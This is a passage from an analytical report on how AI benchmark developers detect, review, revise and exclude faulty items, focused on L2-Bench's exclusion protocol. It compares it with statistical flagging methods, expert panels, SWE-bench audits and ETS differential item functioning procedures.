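User reports are biased because companies have good reason to report faulty references that lower their model's score, but little reason to look for faults that raise it. Corrections based only on these reports would therefore tend to raise scores, particularly for the companies that check most carefully. Maintainers could offset this by also inspecting some of the items that nearly every model passes.

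## Why not delete every item that crosses a cut-off?

Edgell and colleagues decided against "rigid automated thresholds" for L2-Bench, although deleting flagged items automatically would save experts' time and take the decision away from the items' writers, who may be reluctant to lose them. Whether Edgell and colleagues were right depends on how often flags are wrong and how much harm comes from deleting a good item compared with keeping a bad one.

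### The costs of the two errors

A developer can make a mistake by keeping a faulty item or by removing a sound one. In a benchmark of 1,000 equally weighted items, a single item can change a system's score by only about 0.1 percentage points, so one mistake does little harm. The harm grows as mistakes accumulate, especially if they affect the same skill or kind of classroom.

Let *p* be the probability that an item is faulty. The expected costs of the two choices are

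cost of removing = (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong removal

cost of keeping = *p* × cost of a wrong retention

Removing the item is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a wrong removal ÷ (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a wrong retention)

If a wrong removal does three times as much harm as a wrong retention, the developer should remove an item only when the probability of a fault exceeds 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. If both errors do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5.

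The ratio depends on the dataset. To replace an L2-Bench item, the team has to generate a new draft, edit it, get a second expert's approval and find practitioners to rate it, so a ratio above one seems reasonable, though three to one is a guess. If software collects questions by the thousand, a sound one takes almost no effort to replace. Keeping a faulty question might then be ten times as bad as removing a sound one, and in that case the developer should remove anything with more than a 9% chance of being faulty.

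Precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is the average of *p* over those items. At three to one, automatic deletion therefore needs a precision above 75%. L2-Bench's triggers may well fall short. Under the assumptions in earlier sections, only about half of the comment trigger's flags would be correct, as would about half of those from unanimous preference if raters choose evenly between the two answers.

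### Flags from AI systems' answers

Truong and colleagues measured precision directly, although their flags come from AI systems' answers rather than people's ratings. Their method needs only a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

It builds on a common habit. Developers usually sum up a model's performance in one total score, which makes sense if the total captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability. Truong and colleagues assume that it does, and prove that the benchmark must then measure a single ability and follow the Rasch model, a simpler relative of the one described earlier for rater severity:

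P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

Under this model, a more able system has a better chance on every question, so systems that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. Three statistics should therefore be positive, or at least not negative, for every sound question:

- **Average tetrachoric correlation.** A tetrachoric correlation treats right and wrong answers to two questions as signs of two underlying continuous quantities, and estimates how closely these are related. The method averages it over all the pairs that include the question.
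- **Item scalability.** This adds up the question's covariances with all the other questions and compares the sum with the amount of random variation one would expect.
- **Item-total correlation.** This is the ordinary correlation between success on the question and the models' total scores.

Suppose 90 models answer two questions. Fifty get both right, 10 get only the first right, 20 get only the second right, and 10 get neither. The tetrachoric correlation is positive when (both right × both wrong) is larger than (only first × only second). Here 50 × 10 = 500 is larger than 10 × 20 = 200, so the correlation is positive, as expected. Suppose instead the answer key to the first question is wrong. Most of the capable models are then marked wrong on it, and the counts become 15, 10, 55 and 10. The products are now 150 and 550, so the correlation is negative. If the first question shows the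 same pattern with most other questions, it is flagged.

Truong and colleagues tested the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions that 90 models had answered. Earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of these questions (8.8%) invalid, although the paper's introduction puts the share at about 5%. Truong and colleagues used each statistic to rank the questions from most to least suspicious, then counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find while working down the list. All three statistics did better than two simpler methods, one based on the variance of the models' answers and the other on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement. Many of the invalid questions appeared early in the statistics' rankings, but the rate of discovery then fell quickly. Each statistic also missed some invalid questions that another one found.

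In a second test, the researchers used tetrachoric correlation alone to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and AI safety. Experts then checked the questions, except in some factual subjects, where reviewers used public reference works. The highest precision across the nine benchmarks was 84%, or 42 faulty questions out of 50. That is above 75%, but automatic deletion would still have removed eight sound questions.

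The nine results are also hard to compare because 50 questions make up a fifth of the clinical knowledge set (252 questions) and less than 1% of AIR-Bench (5,693).

Precision also needs comparing with what reviewers would find without any flags. When people inspected the first 100 questions in GSM8K, they judged about 30 invalid, so reading in order gave a precision of about 30%. About 28 of the 30 had marking problems, like the rejected "$7.00" mentioned earlier. Correcting the marker would fix all of these, so deleting them would waste usable questions, even if they were correctly flagged.

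The labels used to test the flags are also incomplete. An expert guided by the statistics found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier reviewers had missed. Truong and colleagues therefore call the older labels a "biased subset" of all invalid questions. Some flags counted as false alarms in the first test were probably correct.

### Sound items that look faulty

Assuming a single ability is a particular problem for L2-Bench, which covers twelve competencies. A model that writes excellent lesson plans may be bad at comforting an anxious learner. If so, good items about learners' emotions could correlate weakly or negatively with the rest, and automatic deletion would remove them first. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that tetrachoric correlations can favour redundant questions and narrow what a benchmark measures.

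Very hard items can also look faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flags an item when stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match its key. This usually means the key is wrong, but strong models may also agree on a tempting wrong answer while weak ones guess. The models' answers alone don't show which is true, so the paper treats flagged items as a queue for review.

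Its results also put numbers on the drop in precision further down the list. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or too subjective to have one best answer. Precision was 92.7% in the more suspicious half, which implies about 69% in the other half. The list as a whole passes the 75% test, but a developer who deleted all of it would be removing too many sound items from the second half. (An AI model, GPT-5.4, supplied the verdicts by weighing up other models' judgements, so these figures are approximate.)

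Because of this decline, a ranking is often more useful than a cut-off. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, rank items with a new statistic that also handles partial scores, such as L2-Bench's percentages. For each pair of items, they fit the best curve that never slopes downwards and measure how much of the variation in one item's scores the curve explains. They make the result negative if success on one item goes with failure on the other. They then average the results over all of an item's pairs, and reviewers start with the items that have the lowest averages.

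They judge a ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item comes before a randomly chosen sound one. By this measure, their statistic was among the best on three AI benchmarks and two tests taken by people. Reviewers can work down the ranking until they run out of time, so nobody needs to decide in advance which score counts as faulty.

### Faults that flags miss

Sensitivity, the share of faulty items that get flagged, is often much lower than precision. In the item response theory audit, about 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items were also mislabelled or subjective, which is about 550 items. About 710 flagged items were faulty, so sensitivity was only about 56%. Deleting every flagged item would have left about 44% of the faulty items in the dataset.

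Other checks have done worse. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic signals on 373 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Experts had checked the same questions and found nine faulty, and each signal caught two to four of those. Nine faults are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but every signal missed more than half. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an older model, found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified. It caught all 7 duplicates but only 1 of 23 off-topic flaws and 1 of 6 incorrect or missing answers.

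Overall accuracy can hide such failures. The same paper discusses SAQUET, which automatically checks multiple-choice questions for 19 possible flaws. It was 94.13% accurate over 5,149 decisions, one for each flaw in each of 271 questions. People had marked a flaw in only 356 of those cases, so a checker that never reported a flaw would have been 93.1% accurate.

### Combining several signals

If each signal misses different faults, using several together should catch more. Truong and colleagues compared three ways of combining their three statistics into a single flag. An OR rule flags a question when any statistic is suspicious, a majority rule when at least two are, and an AND rule only when all three are. On GSM8K, the AND rule found invalid questions fastest at first but found fewer in total than the OR rule. The majority rule fell between the two.

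To estimate the size of the trade-off, suppose that 65 of 1,300 items are faulty and that each of three signals catches 60% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 39 | 62 | 60% | 39% |
| OR (any signal) | 61 | 176 | 94% | 26% |
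| Majority (at least two) | 42 | 9 | 65% | 82% |
| AND (all three) | 14 | 0 | 22% | 99% |

The OR rule catches nearly every faulty item, but three-quarters of its flags are wrong, so it is suitable only for choosing items to review. The majority and AND rules are precise enough for automatic deletion at three to one. However, the errors of real signals are rarely independent. Truong and colleagues calculate all three signals from the same answers, so a sound but unusual question is likely to look suspicious on all three. Requiring two or three votes therefore removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

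L2-Bench uses an OR rule, in which any one of five triggers is enough to flag an item. The full protocol therefore flags items more readily than any single trigger would. An AND rule, which would require all five, would make no sense because the triggers detect different faults. For example, a poor reference answer gives raters no reason to call the task unrealistic. As noted earlier, five ratings on a single scale cannot meet both the low-mean and high-disagreement conditions at once.

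### Strict rules in practice

Some developers do delete items automatically. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a large multiple-choice benchmark in Urdu, about half of which comes from Pakistani exam papers. The exam papers had no answer keys, so two annotators answered each question. Tabassum and colleagues kept a question only if both annotators chose the same answer and neither flagged a problem or was unsure.

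This rule removed 3,106 of 17,565 questions (17.7%), leaving 14,459. Of those removed, 1,611 (51.9%) were excluded for disagreement about the answer, 1,247 for flagged problems, 243 because an annotator was unsure, and five because they had only one annotation. No expert rechecked the excluded questions to see which were sound.

Many of the questions the annotators disagreed on were probably sound. Among questions with both annotations and no flags or unsure answers, the two annotators agreed 90% of the time. Two people who each answer about 95% of questions correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, would agree about that often. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain all 1,611 disagreements, even if none of the questions were faulty.

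People also make more mistakes on hard questions, so the rule may have made the benchmark easier. If annotators were right 98% of the time on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, the rule would remove 4% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones.

There is still a good case for the rule. If the annotators made mistakes independently, they would both choose the same wrong answer on only about 14 questions, so almost all of the resulting keys would be correct. Software had extracted the questions from exam papers, and plenty remained after the deletions. A third opinion on the 1,611 disputed questions might have been a better compromise, as it would have added less than 5% to the annotation work. The same 17.7% loss would remove 230 of L2-Bench's 1,300 planned items, but L2-Bench has room to exclude only 50.

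OpenAI used an even stricter rule for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. An AI system receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier set. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the description lacked necessary detail and, separately, on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

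OpenAI says it combines the ratings "conservatively", meaning that it removes a task when in doubt. L2-Bench's protocol uses the word in the opposite sense. If each annotator wrongly gave a sound task a severe rating 10% of the time, OpenAI's rule would remove 27% of sound tasks. The rule actually removed 68.3% of all tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably "overzealous".

The losses were uneven between long and short tasks. About 22% of the screened tasks, or 377, would have taken an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI tried to keep as many of these as possible, but the final set of 500 has only 45. If no other long tasks passed the filter, it removed 88% of them, compared with 63% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may well be faulty more often, but a developer who wants to test AI systems on them has few left to use.

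Despite all these deletions, many faulty tasks remained. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty, basing this partly on how much the screening had removed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had chosen tasks that its model struggled with, so this percentage does not apply to the whole set. But those 82 tasks alone are 16.4% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

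One hidden test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Annotators can easily overlook this because they have to imagine solutions other than the one in front of them. The audit had the advantage of starting from tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions, which reviewing the tasks' wording would not reveal. It stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

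### Should L2-Bench flag more items?

All this supports L2-Bench's decision to have experts review flagged items, but it also weakens the case for cautious cut-offs, which Edgell and colleagues chose partly to avoid excluding too many items. Flagging an item does not exclude it. Experts can dismiss a false alarm, while a faulty item that no trigger flags goes straight into the released dataset. The first stage should therefore flag generously and let the experts dismiss the false alarms.

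Edgell and colleagues make this argument about their marking model. They would rather it fail some acceptable answers than pass poor ones, because people can review the failures and poor answers that pass might harm learners.

The cost calculation supports the objection too. If experts always judge correctly, reviewing an item is better than simply keeping it when

*p* > cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong retention

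Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and keeping a faulty item is as bad as losing five hours of expert work. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. If 5% of all items are faulty, an item needs to be only slightly more suspicious than average to justify review. The 7% threshold is far below the 75% required for automatic deletion. L2-Bench's cut-offs, which are meant to catch only clear problems, seem closer to 75%.

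Scarce expert time is a reason to limit the number of reviews, but the limit could be much higher than the few dozen items that cautious triggers might flag. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 1,300 items would take 433 hours, or about twelve weeks for one full-time reviewer. Experts have also already edited and approved every item, so another look without new evidence might reveal little. But reviewing the 200 most suspicious items would take only 67 hours, compared with the 2,400 hours planned for the raters.

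Another reply is that the ratings are too noisy. In the pilot, ratings of the same rubric were no more alike than ratings of different rubrics, so a looser cut-off would mostly add items that happened to get severe raters. This is true, but faulty items also get through when they happen to get generous raters, and a strict cut-off makes that worse. More ratings per item would help with both problems.

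Asking raters directly whether an item has a fatal flaw might also help, although the evidence is thin. *BenchBench* asked raters this question and compared their answers with an automatic measure of broken items across the six AI models that wrote the items. The correlation was 0.46, but there were so few flawed items that the uncertainty interval ran from −0.57 to 1.00.

The most convincing reply is that generous flagging can reduce coverage, because experts sometimes remove sound items by mistake. In the earlier comment-trigger example, flagging items after one comment instead of two added 23 correct flags and 251 false ones. If experts wrongly removed 5% of the sound items they reviewed, the looser rule would remove about 13 more sound items. If losing a sound item counts three times as much as keeping a faulty one, that loss outweighs catching 23 more faulty items. The looser rule is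 worthwhile only if experts wrongly remove less than about 3% of the sound items they review, even before counting their time. The loss would be smaller if they revised doubtful items instead of removing them, since an item usually remains usable after an unnecessary revision.

How well generous flagging works also depends on how common faults are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, or 39%. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, so the filter's precision was 87%. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

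The filter was precise largely because so many tasks were broken. It flagged 37 tasks that the engineers did not count as broken, which is at least 7.7% of all the sound tasks. If 5% of L2-Bench's 1,300 items were faulty, the filter would wrongly flag about 95 sound items at that rate. Even if it caught all 65 faulty items, its precision would be only about 41%. That is easily high enough to justify reviewing the flagged items, but too low to justify deleting them all.

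L2-Bench could flag more generously without overwhelming its experts by ranking the items and reviewing them in batches of 50, starting with the most suspicious. At a review threshold of 7%, the experts would stop when a batch contained fewer than three or four faulty items. They could also review a random sample of the remaining items, a step that neither the L2-Bench protocol nor OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro includes. If they sampled 100 items and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the remaining items were faulty.

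## How do experts decide whether to keep, revise or remove an item?

When the L2-Bench development team reviews a flagged item, it considers whether the raters found a real fault or merely disagree about teaching, how the team has treated similar items, and whether the item can be revised instead of excluded. Edgell and colleagues do not state how many experts review an item or what happens when they disagree.

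### One item, three outcomes

The decision can depend on small details, as in this invented example. A teacher pastes in a twelve-year-old learner's paragraph with nine mistakes and asks for help with feedback. One task criterion awards 8 points for correcting all nine. Five raters rate the rubric's adequacy as 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5. The standard deviation is 2.05, just high enough to flag the item. The two raters who chose 1 left comments: "Correcting everything would crush a child of this age" and "Good feedback picks out one or two things."

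Both comments object to the same criterion. They could reflect a belief about teaching or a fault in the rubric, and the reviewers have to reread the item to find out which.

The reviewers should keep the item if the teacher asked the AI system to correct every mistake, perhaps because the class is practising proofreading, and nothing else in the rubric conflicts with this request. The two critics would then be objecting to the teacher's method, which other teachers also use, and an AI system that ignored the request should lose points.

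Reviewers should revise the item if the teacher asked only for "some feedback". One of L2-Bench's consensus criteria awards 5 points for giving feedback only on the most important areas. An answer that corrects all nine mistakes loses those 5 points, while one that discusses only two loses the 8 points for the task criterion. The rubric contradicts itself, so no answer can get full marks, including the reference answer. The reviewers could replace the task criterion with one that rewards correcting the most serious mistake, then edit the reference answer to match.

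Removing an item makes sense when the fault affects all of it. Suppose an AI model drafted the child's paragraph, and the reviewers can tell that no learner would have written it because it uses the past perfect correctly but gets "I am" wrong. Another consensus criterion awards 5 points for estimating the likely causes of an error, but mistakes the model invented have no likely cause. Replacing the paragraph would also require new criteria and a new reference answer, so the reviewers would effectively be writing a new item.

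Comparing similar items matters most when the reviewers find a fault they can fix. If a prompt template led the drafting model to write one self-contradictory rubric, it probably led to others among the competency's 108 or so planned items. Not all of them will be flagged. If half of all raters would give such a rubric a 1 and the other half a 5, the scores from a panel of five would trigger neither a low-mean flag nor a disagreement flag 19% of the time. Reviewers who corrected only the flagged items would leave the same fault in items that happened to get more generous raters.

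### New ratings for revised items

After a revision, the old ratings no longer apply, and the new wording may introduce a new fault. For example, the replacement criterion suggested above rewards correcting the most serious mistake, and the consensus criterion rewards concentrating on the most important areas, so an answer could earn points twice for one quality. When L2-Bench's experts edit a draft, a different expert approves the result, but the exclusion protocol does not mention a second round of practitioner ratings.

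Better ratings after a revision are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, since some items are flagged only because they happened to get harsh raters. Under the assumptions used earlier for low averages, five raters would flag an item with a true mean of 3.0 about 13% of the time. If five new people then rated the same item without any changes, it would pass about 87% of the time.

The team could therefore set a higher threshold for a revised item than for a new one. If it required a mean of at least 3.5, an item that the revision had left at a true mean of 3.0 would pass 13% of the time, and one that the revision had raised to 4.0 would pass 87% of the time.

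Having five people rate each of 50 revised items, at about 15 minutes per item, would take about 63 hours, or about 4% of the time planned for the original ratings. The raters should be new to the item and unaware that it is a revision. The team could also ask the two original critics whether the change answers their objection, but the critics would be looking for the old fault and might overlook a new one.

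### BioEVAL's audit

An audit of a bioengineering benchmark shows how a larger panel can make these decisions. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 AI models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions written by research groups in North America, Europe and Asia. They then picked 40 questions for review: the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly (three at most) and 20 of the 31 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the two sets together and did not tell the reviewers how the models had done.

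Seventeen experts from the participating groups took part. Each voted only on questions in their own field, choosing "retain", "revise" or "remove" and giving a reason. They cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question and a range from two to twelve. Ye and colleagues turned the votes into decisions with these rules:

- The panel has reached a consensus if at least three experts voted and at least two-thirds of them agree on whether the question needs a change.
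- If it needs a change, the question is removed only when votes for removal outnumber votes for revision. A vote for "revise or remove" counts as half a vote for each.
- A question with fewer than three votes stays in if nobody objected.
- A question on which the panel is split goes back for revision.

| | Hardest 20 | Easiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |
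| Share of votes for "retain" | 36% | 78% |

The panel wanted changes to 16 of the hardest questions and 5 of the easiest, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0012). In many cases the models had apparently failed because the question was poor. Reviewers complained about ambiguous phrasing, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer. Most faults were repairable, and the rules also favour repair, so only two questions were removed. Ye and colleagues excluded all 21 from the reported scores and plan to restore the 19 repairable ones after revising them.

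For comparison, the easy questions show how often reviewers object to a question that gave the models no trouble. Experts voted against keeping an easy question 22% of the time. Some of the five they sent back may be faulty in ways that don't stop a model from guessing the intended answer, while others may have drawn objections by chance. If objections at that rate fell at random, 30% of questions with five votes would go back for revision, and 12% of those with six.

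The percentages differ so much because a question is sent back unless at least two-thirds of its reviewers approve it. With five reviewers, two objections are enough to send it back, since three out of five is only 60%. With six, it takes three. Giving every question the same number of reviewers would avoid this difference, but that would be hard to arrange when few people know the field.

### How often experts agree

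A panel's decision also depends on which experts are on it. In *WirelessMathBench-XL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five specialists, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, screen problems for a benchmark on the mathematics of wireless communication. The specialists scored problems from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a vote to include the problem.

Li and colleagues compared 2,456 pairs of scores, each pair given by two specialists to the same problem. The scores were identical in 32.5% of pairs and within one point of each other in 79.6%. The two specialists agreed on whether to include the problem in 64.1% of pairs. Since specialists voted to include problems about 69% of the time, chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.164.

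These figures imply that a second specialist would reject a problem about 42% of the time if the first had rejected it, and 26% of the time if the first had accepted it. A single specialist's rejection is therefore rather weak evidence that a problem is faulty.

Part of the disagreement comes from turning a five-point scale into a yes-or-no decision. In 45.2% of the pairs that disagreed about inclusion, one specialist gave a 2 and the other a 3. An automatic filter had already removed many of the worst problems, which left fewer easy decisions. L2-Bench's reviewers would face similar difficulties, because many flagged items are borderline and teaching has fewer settled answers than mathematics.

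Adding experts would make the decisions more accurate. Suppose every problem is either sound or faulty, and experts make mistakes independently and equally often on both kinds. Agreement of 64.1% between two experts would then mean that each is right about 77% of the time. A majority of three would be right 86% of the time, and a majority of five 91%. The gain would be smaller if the experts tended to make the same mistakes.

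Removal could also require stronger agreement than revision. Under the same assumptions, a rule that required all three experts to vote for removal would remove 1.3% of sound items and 45% of faulty ones. The team could send the remaining items for revision if at least one expert had objected to them. Some sound items would be revised unnecessarily, but this usually does less harm than losing them.

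### Reviewers who judge their own items

When experts disagree this often, their interests can easily influence the outcome. L2-Bench's development team reviews the same items it wrote, edited and approved. Its members may be reluctant to admit that an item they approved is faulty, and each time they remove one, they must either replace it or count it toward their limit of 50 exclusions.

Reviewers in other projects had the same conflict. All five specialists who screened the wireless problems had either written the paper or worked with people who did. When Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions in AIR-Bench, the reviewer was one of the benchmark's original authors. BioEVAL's panel came from groups that had contributed questions, and its coordinating team made the final decisions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this "concentrates editorial authority narrowly", and they want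 a standing review panel from several institutions.

It is still useful to involve the authors because they know what each item is meant to test. An outsider might "correct" an L2-Bench task by adding details that the author left out on purpose. The authors could explain an item's purpose and draft any revision, while someone else decides whether the item stays.

Hiding information from reviewers can reduce bias even when no outside reviewers are available. A reviewer who knows that every model failed a question may assume that it is broken, or may defend it as successfully difficult. BioEVAL's reviewers did not know which questions every model had failed, but they may have known who wrote each question. L2-Bench's reviewers cannot work entirely blind because they have to consider the raters' comments, but they could first judge each item without seeing the ratings or comments, then read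 these and record any change of mind.

Mixing in some unflagged items, as Ye and colleagues did with easy questions, would also keep reviewers from assuming that every item they see is faulty. If reviewers wanted to remove unflagged items almost as often as flagged ones, either the flags or the reviewers would be unreliable.

Rules fixed in advance make it harder to choose whichever decision suits the team. Ye and colleagues set their rules for undecided questions beforehand, but they still had to interpret the replies, which arrived in seven formats. When a reviewer only answered the question, the team counted the reply as a vote to retain it. The rule as described makes no exception for an answer that differs from the key, which could be a sign of a fault. A standard form with a compulsory vote would have avoided the need to infer votes from replies.

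### Flags and committees in educational testing

Test developers were dividing decisions between statistics and judgement in a similar way long before AI benchmarks existed. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes the procedure at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when people from different groups perform very differently on a question despite having about the same knowledge and skill.

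To measure it, ETS first matches people by their test scores. At each score level, it compares a reference group (e.g. men) with a focal group (e.g. women). The Mantel-Haenszel method combines these comparisons into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(R₁ × F₀ ÷ N) ÷ Σ(R₀ × F₁ ÷ N)

R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of people in the reference group who answered the question correctly and incorrectly, F₁ and F₀ are the same for the focal group, and N is everyone at that score level. ETS converts the result to its own scale of difficulty:

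DIF value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

A negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. For example, a value of −1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.89. If 75% of the reference group at some score level answered the question correctly, about 61% of the focal group would. ETS sorts questions into three classes by the size of the value, ignoring its sign:

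| Class | Condition | Use in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero | Preferred |
| B | Neither A nor C | Allowed if class A has too few suitable questions |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0 | Only if the question is essential and reviewers judge it unbiased |

A high value is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't prove bias. Zieky describes a question on breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same total scores do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, since all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. A question can also have a high value because it measures a skill that the rest of the test barely covers, such as geometry in a test that is mostly algebra. People with the same total score may then differ in their geometry skills.

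When an item divides its raters, L2-Bench's reviewers also have to decide whether the cause is a fault or something the item ought to measure. A flagged item stays in L2-Bench unless the experts decide to exclude it. ETS instead leaves class C questions out of a new test by default, and makes an exception only if a developer documents why the test needs the question, explains why the difference is fair, and gets an independent reviewer to confirm that the choice was necessary. ETS can apply this stricter rule when it has a large pool of questions to choose from.

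When ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test, it reviews every class C question before reporting scores and leaves out any that reviewers judge possibly unfair. Zieky notes that developers might be too lenient with questions they chose themselves, so several people who did not work on the test review each question, and reviewers from outside ETS join the sessions.

Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the class C rule often detects few of the questions with DIF, even in large samples.

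Looser cut-offs would give the committees more false flags to review. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* used simulations to test the Mantel-Haenszel method and found that it produced false flags about as often as expected. So if only about 5% of a test's questions are flagged, chance could account for a large share of those flags. The study supports having people review the flags, since a stricter cut-off would also lose some of the correct ones.

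### A language model as first reviewer

Expert panels are expensive, so Truong and colleagues tried having a language model do the first review. They gave OpenAI's o1 a question, its answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to classify the question as valid or invalid. If the question was invalid, o1 also had to choose one of three faults (ambiguous wording, a wrong key or a marking problem) and briefly justify the choice. Human experts then checked o1's reasoning, which takes less time than investigating each question from scratch.

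They tested this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 of which people had judged invalid, and reported a precision of 98%. That figure is puzzling, because a model that correctly flagged all 30 would have a precision of 97% with one false alarm and 100% with none. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that the model classified correctly. If so, it made two mistakes, which would still be a very good result.

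However, the test was easy for a language model. Nearly all of the invalid questions had the marking problems described earlier, which a model can find by checking whether two answers mean the same thing. Only about one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous, so the result is almost no evidence of how well a model finds those faults. GSM8K is also simple enough for o1 to solve nearly every question itself and compare its answer with the key. A reviewer of teaching tasks has no correct answer to use for that comparison.

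Li and colleagues had less encouraging results with GPT-4o, which they used to filter the wireless problems before specialists scored them. Of the 5,205 candidates that reached the specialists, 1,178 (22.6%) did not make it into the benchmark. One question asked what replaces the "full key matrix" without defining the term. GPT-4o detected the missing definition but still gave the question a 3, which was enough to pass, while the human score was 1. Both o1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and current models are much better at mathematics, but that does not make them good at judging whether a task suits a classroom.

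For L2-Bench, a first review by a model would probably be most useful for narrow checks that people find tedious. The model could search all 108 feedback items for criteria that contradict each other, or compare a holiday mentioned in a task with the local school calendar. As with sorting comments, a model unrelated to Claude would be better, and experts should inspect a sample of the items it passes.

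## What happens to excluded items, and how does exclusion change scores?

Edgell and colleagues planned to run their exclusion protocol after the practitioner study of March 2026, remove up to 50 items, and then release the dataset. They released it in July 2026 with 1,000 items. Neither the results paper nor the dataset announcement reports how many items the team flagged, revised or excluded, and neither mentions the archive that the protocol calls for.

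### What L2-Bench did in practice

In the results paper, Edgell and colleagues report scores on all 1,000 items and on a "validated" subset, the 504 items they had sampled for the study. All 504 are apparently still in the dataset. If reviewers had excluded any, the subset should be smaller, unless the team added replacements and counted those as validated too. The most likely number of exclusions resulting from the study is therefore zero.

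That would be surprising if the team had applied the triggers as written. Practitioners chose the AI system's answer 48.7% of the time, and many items had only one or two raters, so by chance alone, all of an item's raters would have preferred the AI's answer on almost 70 of the 474 rated items. The experts may have dismissed or repaired every flagged item, or the team may have judged three ratings per item too few for the protocol and not run it. Oxford University Press thanks the practitioners for helping identify where to focus in "future iterations", so the team may also be saving some of the criticism for a later version.

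The word "validated" is too strong in any case, because 526 of the 1,000 released items have no practitioner ratings. Of these, 496 were never in the sample, and the other 30 were among the 504 sampled items but have no ratings in the final data. All five triggers depend on ratings, comparisons or comments, so they cannot flag any of these items. If 5% of items are faulty, about 26 of the unrated ones are, and only the experts who edited and approved the drafts could have caught them.

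Edgell and colleagues argue that the sample represents the whole dataset because the same process produced every item. This is a good argument about averages. If teachers find the sampled tasks realistic, they would probably find the others realistic too. But we can't use a sample to identify the faulty items outside it. Getting three ratings for each of the 526 items would take 1,578 ratings, slightly more than the 1,447 that the March study collected.

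### What to keep in an archive

An archive is useful only if someone who was not at the review can reconstruct the decision. The table shows a possible entry for the invented feedback item from the previous section, in the version where the reviewers remove it.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Full task, rubric and reference answer, exactly as the raters saw them |
| Ratings | Adequacy 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, with a code for each rater |
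| Comments | "Correcting everything would crush a child of this age"; "Good feedback picks out one or two things" |
| Trigger | Standard deviation of 2.05 (dividing by *n* − 1) |
| Decision | Removed, with the date and the number of reviewers for and against |
| Reason | An AI model invented the learner's mistakes, so nobody can diagnose their causes |
| Version | Present in the draft dataset, absent from version 1.0 |

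A second expert can use such a record to judge the item afresh and compare verdicts. In this example, the expert would see that the flag led reviewers to remove the item for a fault none of the raters had mentioned. This is useful to know when deciding how much to rely on raters' comments.

The record also makes it possible to restore an item. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,365 questions on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and on operating one manufacturer's scanners. Radau left out one question about eye safety because its answer had to be checked against current guidance from the American College of Radiology. The question may be sound, so an archive should mark it as pending and note which guidance to check.

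Testing other thresholds requires data on more than the excluded items. If the L2-Bench team raised the cut-off for mean adequacy from 2.5 to 3.0, the newly flagged items would be ones that passed the first time, so they would not be in an archive of exclusions. To calculate what share of the flags were correct, the team would also need the items that were flagged but kept. The protocol provides for an archive of excluded items only. Keeping the ratings and decisions for every item would take almost no extra work, since the data already exist.

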